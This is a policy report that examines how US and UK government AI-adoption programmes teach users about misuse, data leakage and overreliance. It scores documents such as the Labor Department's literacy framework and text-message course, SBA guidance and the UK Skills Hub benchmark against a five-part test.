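# Safety Content in Government Programmes That Promote AI Adoption

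## What counts as an adoption programme, and how can its safety content be measured?

Canada published the first national strategy for artificial intelligence (AI) in 2017. Faveri and Bhasin (2026), in *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, counted 95 countries with one by the end of 2025. Governments also run more practical schemes to bring AI into places such as dental practices and tax offices, which a strategy does not do by itself.

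An adoption programme is a government scheme whose stated aim is to get more people, firms or agencies to use AI. This includes a ministry training its own clerks to use AI, but not AI laws, research grants or the testing of new models, even where they speed adoption. Safety content is anything in a programme that tells users about a risk of using AI or what to do about it, such as a lesson, a line in a checklist or a clause in a grant contract. It matters because these programmes target people who have not yet used AI, and the government's course may be the only instruction some of them ever get.

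### Five instruments

Public courses teach workers or whole populations. The UK AI Skills Hub offers free online training that the government runs with 23 technology companies, and the OECD's *UK AI Skills Hub* (2026) gives its target as 10 million workers by 2030. Playbooks, such as the Australian industry department's *Guidance for AI Adoption*, guide firms through adopting AI step by step. Advisory centres offer firms expert help and a place to try things out, and the European Union co-funds a network of them, the European Digital Innovation Hubs. Grants and tax breaks lower the price of adoption. Singapore's 2026 budget, for example, let firms deduct four times their spending on AI from taxable income, up to a cap. Some programmes provide free or subsidised tools. The same budget offered six months of premium AI services to Singaporeans who take selected courses.

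The choice of policy instrument limits what a government can do about risk. A playbook can only offer advice, and readers can ignore what it says about privacy. A grant comes with a contract, so the ministry can require precautions as a condition of funding. When the state pays for the AI tool, officials can also choose a version that does not store what users type.

### How many firms use AI

Between a fifth and a third of businesses use AI, according to official figures, depending on the country and how statisticians ask. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 17% to 20% of American firms used AI from December 2025 to early May 2026. In Britain, the Office for National Statistics (ONS) found that 35% of firms with ten or more employees used AI in June 2026, up from about 12% in late 2023. The latest European Union figure is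 20% of firms that size in 2025. The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies* reports a range from 5.2% in Romania to 42% in Denmark.

These figures are not directly comparable, because the American one includes the smallest firms, which use AI least, and the British headline figure excludes them. The Census Bureau also changed its question in November 2025, from AI use in producing goods or services to use in any business function, so its older figures can't serve as a baseline for the new ones. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, reports that 18% of American firms used AI around the turn of the year, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees.

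The gap between firms and workers bears more directly on safety. ONS found that 55% of working people in Great Britain use AI for work or education, well above the share of firms that report using it. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note (Allen, 2026), found that about 18% of American firms and 41% of workers were using AI at the end of 2025. The worker surveys count some use unrelated to the employer's business, but ONS also suggests that employees may be using the tools independently. If so, workers often use AI tools that no manager chose or read the terms of, and advice aimed only at business owners will miss that use. Free software makes such use more likely, and it is the most common way for British firms in manufacturing, retail and hospitality to get AI.

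### Three risks, and a case of each

Misuse means using AI to harm or deceive others, or in ways that law or workplace rules forbid. In January 2024 a recording spread in which the principal of Pikesville High School, near Baltimore, appeared to make racist and antisemitic remarks. Police in Baltimore County concluded that the school's athletic director had faked it with AI after the principal began looking into the director's handling of school money. The director took a plea deal in 2025, without admitting guilt, and received four months in jail. Warning learners against making such fakes counts as safety content on misuse, and so does preparing them for being deceived or harmed by them.

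Data leakage happens when confidential or personal information leaves its owner's control because someone entered it into an AI tool or connected the tool to it. It does not require theft. The Australian Signals Directorate, a cyber security and signals intelligence agency, gives an example in a security guide for small businesses. In early 2025 a contractor uploaded names, contact details and health records of people in a government programme to an AI system. The agency does not name the organisation, but the details closely match those in the NSW Reconstruction Authority's *Resilient Homes Program data breach*, so this is very probably the same case. The authority runs a scheme in New South Wales for people with flood-prone homes. Between 12 and 15 March 2025 a temporary worker at the authority put a spreadsheet of more than 12,000 rows into ChatGPT, which the authority had not authorised.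 The authority's first public notice, *Northern Rivers Resilient Homes Program data breach*, put the number of people affected at up to 3,000; forensic analysts later settled on 2,031. The authority has found no sign that anyone else obtained the data.

An independent review later found weaknesses in governance, training and data security, and called for "stronger action-oriented policies". The authority expanded its mandatory training, but it also went beyond advice by restricting manual downloads from core systems and introducing controls that block staff from uploading personal information to AI tools.

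Overreliance means acting on AI output without checking it as carefully as the stakes require. The definition includes the stakes because some output, such as a suggested email subject line, doesn't need checking. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a 2025 case in which a lawyer submitted a court document prepared by AI without checking the cases it cited, which did not exist. The lawyer lost the right to own or run a law practice.

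Some incidents fit more than one definition. The New South Wales worker used an unauthorised tool, so the upload was misuse as well as leakage if the workplace had a rule against it. The comparisons that follow group cases by harm, so if the harm was that information got out, the case and any advice about it belong under data leakage.

### What other researchers have counted

Several teams have recently tried to measure how governments write about AI risk, and their methods are as useful as their numbers. They studied strategies, committee reports and literacy frameworks, which influence adoption programmes, but not the programmes' own courses and playbooks.

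Faveri and Bhasin used the simplest scale. They read 74 national strategies available in English, counting updated editions separately, and built a list of goals, approaches and principles. For each strategy, they copied out the passage that supported an entry and scored the entry 1 if present or 0 if absent. Ethical AI use scored a 1 in 68 of the 74 strategies. Human rights appeared as a goal in only 23, and fewer than 30 encouraged public consultation. A strategy with one sentence on ethics gets the same mark as one with a chapter and a budget, so the 68 shows only how many strategies mention ethical AI use. Faveri and Bhasin similarly judge the commitment to be shallow in a large proportion of the strategies.

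Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, extended the scale to measure depth of discussion. They scored how the 18 published reports of American state AI committees treated benefits and risks in each of nine sectors, giving 0 for no mention, 1 for a passing mention and 2 for a substantial discussion. Benefits scored higher than risks. On government services, the reports earned 30 of a possible 36 points for benefits and 21 for risks, and none mentioned risks in agriculture.

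The same team also counted which risks the reports mentioned, however briefly. The count's categories are close to the three defined above, though its misuse category focuses more on disinformation, fraud and cyberattacks.

| Risk | Share of 18 state reports that mention it | Share of research sources that mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious actors and misuse | 61% | 71% |
| Leaking or inferring private information | 44% | 59% |
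| Overreliance and unsafe use | 27% | 32% |

The research sources in the last column come from a standard catalogue of AI risks. Overreliance comes last of the three risks in both columns, although it is the one an ordinary office worker runs most often. Some mentions of risks also had little content. For example, one state's recommendation to "enact legal protections against misuse of AI" named a risk but gave no practical guidance on it.

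*Global Index on Responsible AI* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) addresses another weakness of counting documents, which is that a government may not carry them out. Researchers in 135 countries recorded whether a government framework existed, whether it was binding, and whether there was evidence of implementation between November 2023 and September 2025. AI literacy, the skills and knowledge people need to use AI and judge its output, was among the strongest areas, with frameworks in 71 countries and some activity in 106. Across all topics, the researchers found evidence of implementation in only 55% of cases with an active framework. In developing countries, 78% of framework cases were non-binding, compared with 42% in developed countries.

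Other studies rely on close reading. Lund and Teel (2026), in *AI Literacy*, compared four literacy frameworks, from the US Department of Labor, UNESCO, Penn State University and a joint project of the European Commission and the OECD. All four centre on operating the tools, evaluating their output and using them responsibly. Lund and Teel object that this trains careful consumers who never learn to question how the systems are built or governed. The frameworks do address overreliance, since evaluating output guards against it, but "responsible use" could mean anything from a strict rule about customer data to very little. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026) compared African national strategies, rating each on tone, emphasis on development, attention to safety and depth. It found that the strategies present AI first as a development opportunity and generally put risk second.

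### The five-part test

Counting words or lessons would be an easy way to compare programmes, but the results would often be wrong. *Fault Lines* (2026), a study of AI in UK public services, describes an example from British guidance for civil servants. An early version told them to "never put sensitive information or personal data into these tools". Two longer documents, each with ten principles, then replaced it. Safety content increased by word count, but for a clerk with a case file open, the single sentence was more useful than a page about the importance of data protection.

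The ten principles have some merit because they cover matters that the one-line rule leaves out, such as overreliance. The rule also did not solve the problem it addressed. Interviewees in *Fault Lines* described council staff secretly putting internal case notes into public AI models. But the rule was written for civil servants, not council staff, so these accounts are little evidence of whether it worked for them.

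A useful test therefore has to look at what a caution would let a user do. The same five questions apply to each country's programmes, separately for misuse, data leakage and overreliance:

1. Does the material name the risk? "Use AI responsibly" does not. "The provider may keep what you type" does.
2. Is there an instruction specific enough to follow? A fair check is whether a colleague looking over the user's shoulder could tell if the user had obeyed it. "Protect privacy" fails. "Remove names and addresses before you paste" passes.
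3. Does the caution come before the programme tells the user to act? A course that has learners paste in a work document in the first lesson and reaches confidentiality in the sixth has the order wrong, because nobody can reliably take back an upload.
4. Is anything required, or is it all advice? Requirements include a compulsory module, a technical block and a funding condition, meaning a safety requirement that a firm must meet to receive a grant, tax break or subsidised tool.
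5. Does it cover AI agents as well as chatbots? An AI agent is a system that takes actions, such as sending messages or editing files, as well as answering questions.

The first, second and fourth questions draw on the published analyses, which distinguish between whether safety content is present, how deep it is and whether it is obligatory. The question about agents reflects changes in the tools. Most advice on data leakage is written for people who type or paste something, but someone who connects an agent to a shared drive exposes everything on it without pasting anything. Advice on overreliance has a similar gap. "Check the answer before you use it" only works if there is time to check, and there is none once an agent has sent the email. The British one-line rule does well on the second question but poorly on the one about agents.

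The five answers form a profile, because adding them into a score would bring back the problem with counting. A programme that names all three risks but gives no usable instruction on any of them has done less than one that deals properly with leakage and ignores the rest, yet a tally might rank the first programme higher. Some answers will also require judgement, especially on whether an instruction is specific enough.

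Reviewing a programme's materials cannot show whether anyone else has read them. *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (2026) reports a multi-country survey in which only 8% of British respondents had heard of their government's generative AI framework.

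## What do US programmes tell workers and small firms?

In February 2026 the US Department of Labor published its AI Literacy Framework, which describes what the department thinks every American worker should know about AI. The framework is part of the department's contribution to America's AI Action Plan, a White House strategy from July 2025. According to HR Dive, the Plan called for the "rapid retraining" of workers whom AI displaces and gave the department a role in promoting AI skills.

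Little of the Plan's safety content is for people who use AI at work. The White House wanted research on how AI models reach their answers, tests of the most advanced models for national security risks, and legal standards for deepfake evidence in court. It complained that ordinary workplaces adopt AI too slowly, and it wanted a "try-first" culture across American industry. That left advice on everyday risks to the departments that deal with workers and firms.

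### The AI Literacy Framework

The framework is a guide for people who design training. The Department of Labor sent it to state workforce agencies, job centres, community colleges and apprenticeship agencies as "a resource for program design", and nobody has to follow it. It has five content areas:

1. Understand AI Principles: how AI produces its answers, and why they can be wrong.
2. Explore AI Uses: what the tools can do in different jobs.
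3. Direct AI Effectively: how to write instructions and supply useful background.
4. Evaluate AI Outputs: how to check answers for accuracy, gaps and faulty logic.
5. Use AI Responsibly: how to protect information, follow the rules and stay accountable.

The Department of Labor covers all three everyday risks. Under the first area, it wants workers to learn that AI can be confidently wrong, so that they "verify results and avoid overreliance". Most of the rest comes under the fifth area. Workers should understand "what types of data should not be entered into AI tools", know that people can use the tools for plagiarism, impersonation or harm, and "know how to report issues". The department holds workers "responsible for the decisions and outputs they produce with AI tools", so they have to review an AI response before treating it as final. It also wants them to follow their employer's AI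 policies and take more care where the stakes are higher.

This does well on the first question of the five-part test, because it names each risk. It does less well on the second, because the department never lists the types of data that workers should keep out of AI tools. A hospital and a bakery need different lists, so there is a case for leaving that to whoever writes the course, but the protection then depends on the quality of the course.

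The order of the advice is a bigger problem. Before it reaches the five areas, the department suggests that workers begin by trying an AI tool on routine tasks in their current job, such as drafting emails, summarising reports or organising data. The suggestion doesn't include a reminder to ask whether the employer allows the tool or whether the report is confidential. The upload of flood victims' records in New South Wales could have started this way. The third content area has a similar gap. It teaches workers to supply relevant data because this improves the answers, while the fifth teaches them to withhold some data, and the department leaves course designers to reconcile the two.

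AI agents do not appear in the framework. The department focused mainly on generative AI, meaning tools that produce text, images and other content, and promised regular updates.

### A week of text messages

The Department of Labor then launched its own course, "Make America AI-Ready", on March 24, 2026. The department described it at launch as a free course that anyone can start by texting "READY" to a short number. It takes about ten minutes a day for a week and needs no laptop. Axios' *Labor Department launches AI literacy course* (2026) quotes the department as saying it designed the course for Americans "a little fearful of or unsure about AI". Arist, which specialises in text-message courses, delivers it.

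The full text is public because *Make America AI Ready*, by Castleman, Hafferty and colleagues, reproduces all seven lessons alongside a review for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy.

The day 1 lesson explains that AI finds patterns and makes predictions, and that it can sound confident while being completely wrong. Day 2 introduces the word "hallucination" for a false statement that AI presents as fact, and compares AI to an out-of-date satnav that might direct a driver into a lake. Days 3 and 4 cover prompts, the instructions that users give to AI. These lessons compare a vague prompt to ordering "food" and getting a raw turnip. By day 4 learners are building prompts from a goal, context and a description of the result they want.

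Day 5 covers five roles that AI can play, from drafting emails to comparing options, and lists 13 products to try. Day 6 teaches learners to check AI output using a checklist that covers accuracy, completeness, relevance and soundness. Day 7 covers responsible use and gives learners four rules: protect private information, verify before acting, use your judgement, and treat AI as a partner that does not take over your responsibility.

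Each lesson ends with a quiz and a "challenge of the day". The table shows what the lessons, quizzes and challenges suggest learners put into AI tools, and how many quiz questions cover each risk.

| Day | Subject | What learners put into an AI tool | Quiz questions | On overreliance | On data leakage | On misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | What AI is | A sketch | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | How AI learns | Their job, where they are from and a complaint about work | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
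| 3 | Clear prompts | Details about someone they know | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | Better prompts | A résumé, an email, monthly expenses, photos of their home | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | Uses for AI | A problem at work, with details | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | Checking output | Their area, to find restaurants | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | Responsible use | A description of their job or life | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | | | 21 | 8 | 1 | 0 |

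A question counts towards a risk if choosing the right answer means recognising the risk or a precaution against it. The 21 questions include one open-ended exercise and one poll with no right answer. Two questions on day 5 are borderline. One asks learners to pick the best example of AI complementing their skills, and it counts because they must reject the option of following financial advice "without checking". The other is about a bland social media post, and it does not count because the post is dull rather than wrong, although one of the wrong answers is to publish it as it stands. This gives eight questions on overreliance, though a stricter reader would count seven and a looser one nine. On any of these counts, one question is about data and none is about misuse. The other twelve test how AI works or how to get better results from it.

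### Checking output

The department handles overreliance better than any other risk. On day 7 it tells learners to "match your caution to the consequences" and gives three levels. Meal planning needs little checking, a work email needs a review before it goes out, and medical, legal, financial or safety decisions always need verification. One quiz question asks who is responsible when a coworker submits an AI-written report without reading it and the report contains an invented statistic. The correct answer is the coworker. In another question, a chatbot recommends a Mexican restaurant that has since become a nail salon.

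The instruction to "always verify" could be firmer, because it doesn't specify what to verify against, whereas the framework specifies trusted sources. The course's most usable instruction is in the day 5 quiz, where the right response to AI advice about a symptom is to prepare some questions and see a doctor. Learners practise checking only once, in the day 6 challenge, where they ask AI for local restaurants and fact-check the list.

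The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas took the course and points out in its review, *Can the Department of Labor's AI Readiness Course Make America AI Ready?*, that the lessons leave out sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to agree with their users. Fact-checking misses this kind of error, because a chatbot may warmly endorse someone's plan to quit a job without making a false statement. The firm also argues that the course assumes good judgement instead of building it, so the workers whom AI is most likely to mislead gain the least.

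The Princeton team also criticised the quizzes. Most questions have one obviously correct answer, and some of the wrong answers are absurd, such as "AI likes making things up to test you". The team got similar or identical replies whether its answers were right or wrong. Eight of the 21 questions cover one risk, which is a large share, but a learner can get all eight right without learning much.

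### What happened to misuse

The quizzes don't cover misuse, but the lessons touch on it. On day 6 learners read that AI can produce convincing images, video and audio. The department advises them to check where such material comes from and to look for oddities such as strange hands or warped text. Checking the source should stay useful for longer than looking for strange hands, which becomes less reliable as image generators improve.

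The seven lessons do not warn learners against faking someone's voice or passing off AI work as their own, although the framework lists impersonation and plagiarism. They also omit the framework's lines about reporting problems and following workplace policies. The department's launch announcement described the course as directly aligned with all five content areas, and its headings do match them. The omission about workplace policies probably does the most harm. Many employees use AI tools that no manager chose, and the simplest instruction for them, which they could follow on the first day, would be to ask whether their employer allows the tool.

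### The "power move" and the "never share" rule

The course's best data advice comes on day 7, when the department tells learners, "Never share passwords, Social Security numbers, medical records, or confidential work data". It explains that people who enter confidential data may lose control of how others store or use it, and offers a rule of thumb, "share the task, not the secrets". Most of this advice is specific enough to follow.

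The course's warning about personal data comes in the last lesson. On day 4, the department calls giving AI "your own data to work with" a "power move", and its examples include pasting in a résumé and sharing monthly expenses. A résumé usually includes a name, a phone number and a full work history. The one question on data comes on day 7, and the correct answer is that learners should not enter "full income details". By then, some will already have given a chatbot a breakdown of their spending.

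Castleman and colleagues called this a serious inconsistency and found examples on days 3, 5 and 6 as well. Some of these are weaker. They object that day 6 has users share their address to find a restaurant, but the published lesson asks only for "[your area]", and the symptoms in the day 5 quiz are not medical records. They did not list some more worrying examples, which involve information that belongs to someone else. On day 4 the department suggests pasting in a confusing email, which another person wrote. The correct answer to that day's first quiz question is a prompt asking AI to summarise a long report for a team meeting, which only works if the AI has the report. On day 5 learners take a problem from work, "add details" and put it into their favourite AI tool. A diligent learner could therefore have uploaded an internal report three days before reading never to put confidential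 work data into external tools.

The Princeton team thinks the contradiction reflects a real tension, since AI is often more useful when it knows more about the user. They would move the privacy lesson earlier, explain what can go wrong instead of saying "never", and tell learners about settings such as temporary chats. Moving the lesson has no drawback. Replacing "never" with an explanation is more debatable, because a beginner with ten minutes a day can remember a short list of forbidden items more easily than an account of threats. British civil servants lost a simple rule when longer principles replaced a one-line ban. The department could keep the list, move it to day 3 and change the examples to fit. "Delete your name and contact details, then paste your résumé" would teach the power move and the precaution together.

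### Who wrote the course, and what it promotes

Overall, Castleman and colleagues liked the course and called it a useful start. They praised it for reaching people by text message, steadily emphasising the need to check AI output, holding the human responsible and being honest about AI's limits.

They also suspected that AI had written it. One of them ran selected passages through Pangram, an AI-text detector, which rated them 100% AI-generated. The team gave that result little weight, and detectors do make mistakes. They also noticed that the terminology changes abruptly and that the lessons disagree about private data, which would make sense if someone had generated each lesson separately. Several human writers working without an editor could produce the same faults. The team objected less to the use of AI than to the lack of disclosure and careful human review, which, if they are right,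 is much the same mistake the coworker makes in the department's own quiz.

Michigan Public's *The Labor Department wants to teach you to use AI more* (2026), a report by Huo Jingnan of NPR, the US public radio network, partly answers the question of who wrote the content. Taylor Stockton, the department's chief innovation officer, told NPR that the department developed it and that Arist delivers it for free, without a contracting process, under a White House pledge on AI education. Craig Holman of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, found it suspicious that a company would run a government programme unpaid. The Princeton team had noticed that the last lesson refers learners to an AI summit that Arist sponsors, featuring the motivational speakers Tony Robbins and Dean Graziosi.

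NPR's most alarming finding was that the course links to a video, "101 ways to use AI", that suggests asking a chatbot whether a foraged mushroom is safe to eat. Some wild mushrooms are deadly, and a chatbot can misidentify one from a photograph. This is an especially poor use of AI under the department's own rule that high-stakes decisions always need verification. Stockton declined to answer questions about it, and the department did not respond to NPR's follow-up requests.

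Holman objected to the list of 13 products on day 5, arguing that naming them in a government course promotes private interests with public resources, even if no money changes hands. Stockton replied that the department endorses no company and had picked a diverse range of tools that people may or may not consider. One of the 13, the charting tool Datawrapper, does not use AI, according to its maker. That suggests nobody checked the list closely, which matters for safety as well as ethics because the department does not tell beginners which of the services keep what they type.

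After the last lesson, the course asks people how often they now use AI. It replies "Great!" to those who answer "a few times a week" and challenges those who answer "occasionally" to find one routine task that week where AI can help. It has no equivalent question about whether they check the output or have changed what they paste in. Michael Ioffe, Arist's chief executive, said at a conference in March that early data show the course "very, very meaningfully increases AI usage". That may well be true, but higher usage doesn't show that people are using AI carefully.

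Two specialists in AI and media literacy who spoke to NPR were fairly positive about the course. Mike Caulfield of the University of Washington Bothell called it "a nice little course" that stresses verification well, though he found its tone "a little too rosy" in places. Lauren McFerran, who runs the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the largest US federation of unions, was more critical. She thought it misleading to tell trainees that the big danger in AI is failing to fact-check, when workers worry about being replaced or about managers demanding impossible output. Her description of the course closely matches the quiz count, but it is less clear whether an introductory course should cover those worries. Stockton called the course a starting point and said the department was talking to unions about a further initiative, but the AFL-CIO and two other unions told NPR they had heard nothing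 about it.

### What small firms hear

The Small Business Administration (SBA) backs loans to small firms and helps fund a national network of small business development centres, where owners get advice and training. Its website has a guide to AI that starts with seven ways AI can help a business and then covers the risks.

On data leakage, SBA advises owners: "Try not to feed any sensitive data or proprietary information." It says this keeps the information out of the pool that the system draws on. "Try not to" is weaker than the Labor Department's "never", and the guide does not list what counts as sensitive. SBA also contradicts its own advice, as the Labor Department does, but within a single page. Before the warning, it tells owners, among the benefits, to "use your own client data to make better strategic decisions" and mentions that AI can record and summarise team meetings.

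The advice on overreliance is more specific. SBA says firms that use free AI tools should have another person review everything the tools produce, and that a person should assess every AI-generated message to customers. Owners can follow these instructions unless they work alone, yet SBA recommends AI to people who work alone as a partner for working through ideas. The advice on paid software is worse. SBA states that if AI is part of software a firm has bought, the software's creators are responsible for how it uses AI. An owner could take this to mean that nobody at the firm needs to check. The Labor Department, by contrast, tells workers that they remain responsible for what they produce with AI.

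The guide warns firms to look out for phishing messages that criminals may have written with AI. SBA also wrongly states in the guide that no federal or state law requires businesses to disclose their use of AI. Utah has required disclosure in some dealings with consumers since 2024. A mistake like that in official guidance could be costly for small firms without a lawyer.

The guide has no advice about AI agents, and SBA has since begun helping firms to get them. Nextgov's *SBA partners with Perplexity to launch $25M Main Street AI Accelerator* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the AI company Perplexity announced a joint initiative with SBA. It offers up to 100,000 firms with SBA-backed loans $250 each in credits for Computer, Perplexity's agent system, which Perplexity says connects to hundreds of other products. SBA's advice about what to "feed" an AI tool does not help an owner decide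 which of the firm's accounts to connect. In GovCIO Media & Research's *SBA Sees AI as the 'Great Equalizer' for Small Businesses*, SBA's chief information officer, Hartley Caldwell, described AI as letting "a small company … behave like a big company", though big companies usually also have security staff to decide what an agent may reach.

Local development centres produce their own materials, so the advice owners get depends on where their business is. In North Carolina, *Protecting Your Data* (Statz, 2025) puts confidentiality first and tells firms never to enter personally identifiable information, including names and contact details. That is clearer than anything in SBA's national guide. SBDC's *Artificial Intelligence Resource Guide for Small Businesses* (2025), from a centre in Houston, opens with "Lean in and explore AI!" and then says AI is no substitute for expert guidance from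 the centre's advisers. The Silicon Valley centre joined OpenAI and the California governor's business office to present a workshop in San Jose in August 2026. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for small businesses* promises that owners will leave with "one useful workflow they can reuse". The workshop may well have covered privacy, but its advertised purpose was to get owners using OpenAI's product.

### What Congress would change

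The AI for Main Street Act, a bill before the U.S. Congress, would make AI advice a legal duty of the development centres. The House of Representatives passed it on January 20, 2026, by 395 votes to 14 (Office of Senator Husted, 2026). The House version would require centres to help small firms evaluate AI, provide training on "best practices" and reach out to firms where practical (U.S. Congress, *AI for Main Street Act*). The bill authorises no extra money for this work.

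The bill would require centres to offer guidance on "using artificial intelligence to plan for unexpected circumstances, protect data and intellectual property" and improve cybersecurity. Read literally, this covers using AI to protect data, such as with security software that spots an attack, but not the risk of putting data into AI. Supporters and summaries often do not distinguish between the two. The congress.wiki summary of the Senate version, for example, describes guidance for owners on protecting customer data "when using AI". A centre could teach that under "best practices", as the one in North Carolina already does, but one that taught only the benefits would still comply. The bill does not mention overreliance or misuse.

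A sister bill, the AI-WISE Act, is closer to what small firms need. It would require SBA to work with the National Institute of Standards and Technology to create free online training within 180 days. According to congress.wiki, the training would have to cover AI's capabilities and limits, privacy, risk management and human oversight. Even this bill would set only the topics, and SBA would decide how specific the advice should be.

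Neither bill is law, although some trade articles treat the AI for Main Street Act as if it were. According to The Lobby News, the Senate received it on January 26, 2026 and referred it to the Committee on Small Business and Entrepreneurship. BillTrack50 showed no further action by June. If the Senate does not pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

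### Rules for the government's own use

Federal agencies face much stricter terms when they use AI themselves. In April 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget issued memo M-25-21, which replaced a 2024 Biden administration memo. The new memo requires agencies to write policies on generative AI with safeguards and oversight. For "high-impact" uses, where AI output is a main basis for decisions that seriously affect people's rights or safety, agencies must at least test a system before using it, assess its likely effects, train its operators and give affected people a way to appeal. They must stop using systems that fall short, unless a senior official grants a waiver.

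Other rules cover data. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, described several in its May 2026 report *AI in Small Business Contracting*. Agencies must put cloud services, including those that use AI, through a standard security programme, and their contracts with AI companies must include terms on how the company may use government data. Officials complained to GAO that authorising a new tool is complex and slow because they must first test it and document its security. By contrast, a small firm following SBA's guide starts by trying free tools to see whether they help.

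GAO also asked a panel of 11 experts how AI could help with contracting and research grants for small firms. The panel saw benefits, including less paperwork and better fraud detection. It also discussed overreliance in more depth than any of the advice for workers or owners does. Its concerns included automation bias, the tendency to defer to an automated system's suggestions, and GAO added research on the risk that staff could lose skills they no longer practise. Panelists recommended testing AI results against existing methods, and one stressed being able to trace each output to its source. An accountant could do the same with a chatbot's summary, but the public materials don't describe any method this specific.

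SBA is subject to these rules and has a poor record with them. In March 2025 it paused all of its own AI uses to check them against new executive orders and priorities. The pause was still in effect in April 2026, except for seven small pilot projects, while SBA's public guide continued to encourage owners to experiment. Such caution is understandable in an agency that handles loan applications, but many of its borrowers also hold sensitive records, and the Perplexity offer reached them only two months later.

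A requirement also does little if nobody enforces it. A 2020 executive order and a 2022 law require agencies to publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses. SBA published its first on March 12, 2026. Officials said they had believed there was nothing to report for 2021 to 2023, but GAO found that the agency had been using machine learning to look for fraud in pandemic loans. In 2024 SBA had an internal list of 21 uses and promised on its website to publish an inventory by December. Officials could not explain why it never appeared, because the responsible staff had left and nobody had documented the decisions. GAO recommended written procedures, and SBA agreed. The House has since taken up a bill that would make the agency report to Congress on its AI use every year. *House Bill Forces SBA Annual AI Transparency Reports* (Corbeels, 2026) links the bill to GAO's findings.

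## What do UK programmes teach about risk?

The British government leaves most of the teaching to technology companies. It set a standard, asked companies for free courses that meet it, and gives a badge to anyone who finishes one, whereas the US Department of Labor wrote its own course. What British workers learn about risk therefore depends on how much the standard requires and how strictly officials apply it.

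The training is part of the AI Opportunities Action Plan, which the investor Matt Clifford wrote for the government in January 2025. Clifford treated safety mainly as a job for public bodies. He recommended that ministers keep funding the institute that tests advanced AI models, help regulators build AI expertise and support a market for checking AI systems, partly because people are more willing to adopt technology they trust. The Plan has little on how office workers should or shouldn't use chatbots, so that was left to the training.

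### Ten million workers and a badge

The AI Skills Boost training programme began in June 2025 with 11 companies and a target of 7.5 million workers. In January 2026 the government raised the target to 10 million by 2030, including at least 2 million employees of small and medium-sized firms, and opened the courses to every adult in the UK. The programme aims to make Britain the fastest adopter of AI in the G7, according to the UK government's *Free AI training for all, as government and industry programme expands*.

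People find the courses on the AI Skills Hub, a website that the consultancy PwC UK (2026) designed with Innovate UK, the national innovation agency. The hub most prominently features 14 free "foundation" courses. Companies built them, and Skills England, the government's training agency, checked them against its benchmark of basic AI skills. Learners can earn a badge to put on a CV.

The headline result is 1,001,147 completed courses by January 2026. According to *AI Skills Boost* (2026), an explainer from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), that figure includes training that the companies gave their own staff, advanced courses in machine learning, and courses from a civil service training drive. DSIT would not break the total down by course, citing commercial sensitivity. The companies had delivered all of this training before Skills England published its benchmark,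 which came out on the same day as the figures. The total is therefore very weak evidence of how many people have learned anything about risk.

### Six skills, one of them about risk

The standard itself, Skills England's *AI foundation skills for work benchmark* (2026), is about a page long. It has six skills in three groups.

| Group | Skill | What Skills England says it involves |
|---|---|---|
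| Technical | Writing clear instructions for AI tools | Getting better and more accurate answers |
| Technical | Using AI for routine processes and tasks | Drafting messages, organising information |
| Non-technical | Using simple software that automates work tasks | Sending reminders without writing code |
| Non-technical | Adjusting how an AI tool works to get better results | Choosing tone, or privacy and safety settings |
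| Responsible and ethical | Understanding the risks and consequences of AI use | Deciding when to rely on AI and when to use one's own judgement |
| Responsible and ethical | Analysing information using AI tools | Checking accuracy, spotting errors, recognising patterns and trends |

Of the three everyday risks, Skills England describes only overreliance. It tells course designers that AI "is not always accurate" and wants learners to check what it produces, but doesn't say what to check against or which tasks need the most care. It also awkwardly groups this checking with a quite different skill, reading trends in data, under "analysing information". The agency's chair, Phil Smith (2026), left out the checking when he summarised the benchmark at launch in *AI Skills Boost*, describing the skill as "using simple AI dashboards to interpret data trends". A company working from that summary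 could teach people only to read a sales chart and consider the skill covered.

The benchmark's only mention of data leakage is the word "privacy", given as an example of a setting that users can adjust. Settings matter, since some chatbots let users stop the company from training its models on their conversations, but they don't determine whether a user is allowed to share a client's file. The New South Wales worker who put a spreadsheet of flood victims' records into ChatGPT needed a rule about sharing such files, and the benchmark doesn't have one.

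Misuse does not appear. "Risks and consequences" is broad enough that a company could include a lesson on impersonation or fraud, but nothing requires it to. The American literacy framework, though also only a page or two of principles on this subject, lists plagiarism, impersonation and harm.

Skills England wrote the benchmark for "simple AI tools", which seems to exclude AI agents. But the third skill involves setting up software that sends messages on the user's behalf, which can leave as little chance to check what is sent as an agent does. In the launch announcement, the UK head of Salesforce, one of the companies involved, spoke of training workers to manage "autonomous AI agents".

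The British approach to compulsory content is better than the American one. A British course must cover all six skills, including the one about risk, to carry the badge, whereas course designers can ignore the Labor Department's framework. But a British course can qualify with very little teaching about risk. The government advertises courses that take less than 20 minutes, and one that gave the six skills equal time would spend about three minutes on risk.

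### What the companies teach

Skills England's *AI foundation skills for work* (2026) explains that the companies are using the benchmark to create their courses. The agency then assesses the courses against the same benchmark. Smith's post does not describe how the assessors worked or what teaching on risk they would have considered inadequate.

The public descriptions of the courses don't show what they teach about risk. The consumer finance site thinkmoney lists Google's "Introduction to Generative AI", Accenture's "Digital Skills: Artificial Intelligence", IBM's "Getting started with AI" and "Learn AI for Business Success", by Microsoft and the training company Founderz. It says they cover the evolution of AI, prompt engineering and the use of AI in real workflows. The government's announcement mentions drafting text, creating content and completing administrative tasks. On the five-part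 test, these descriptions name none of the three risks, and they don't show whether a warning about confidential data comes before or after the first exercise. The courses may cover risk better than their descriptions suggest, since those with the badge must cover it somehow. But a manager choosing a course for payroll clerks could not tell from the descriptions which one teaches them to keep salaries out of a chatbot.

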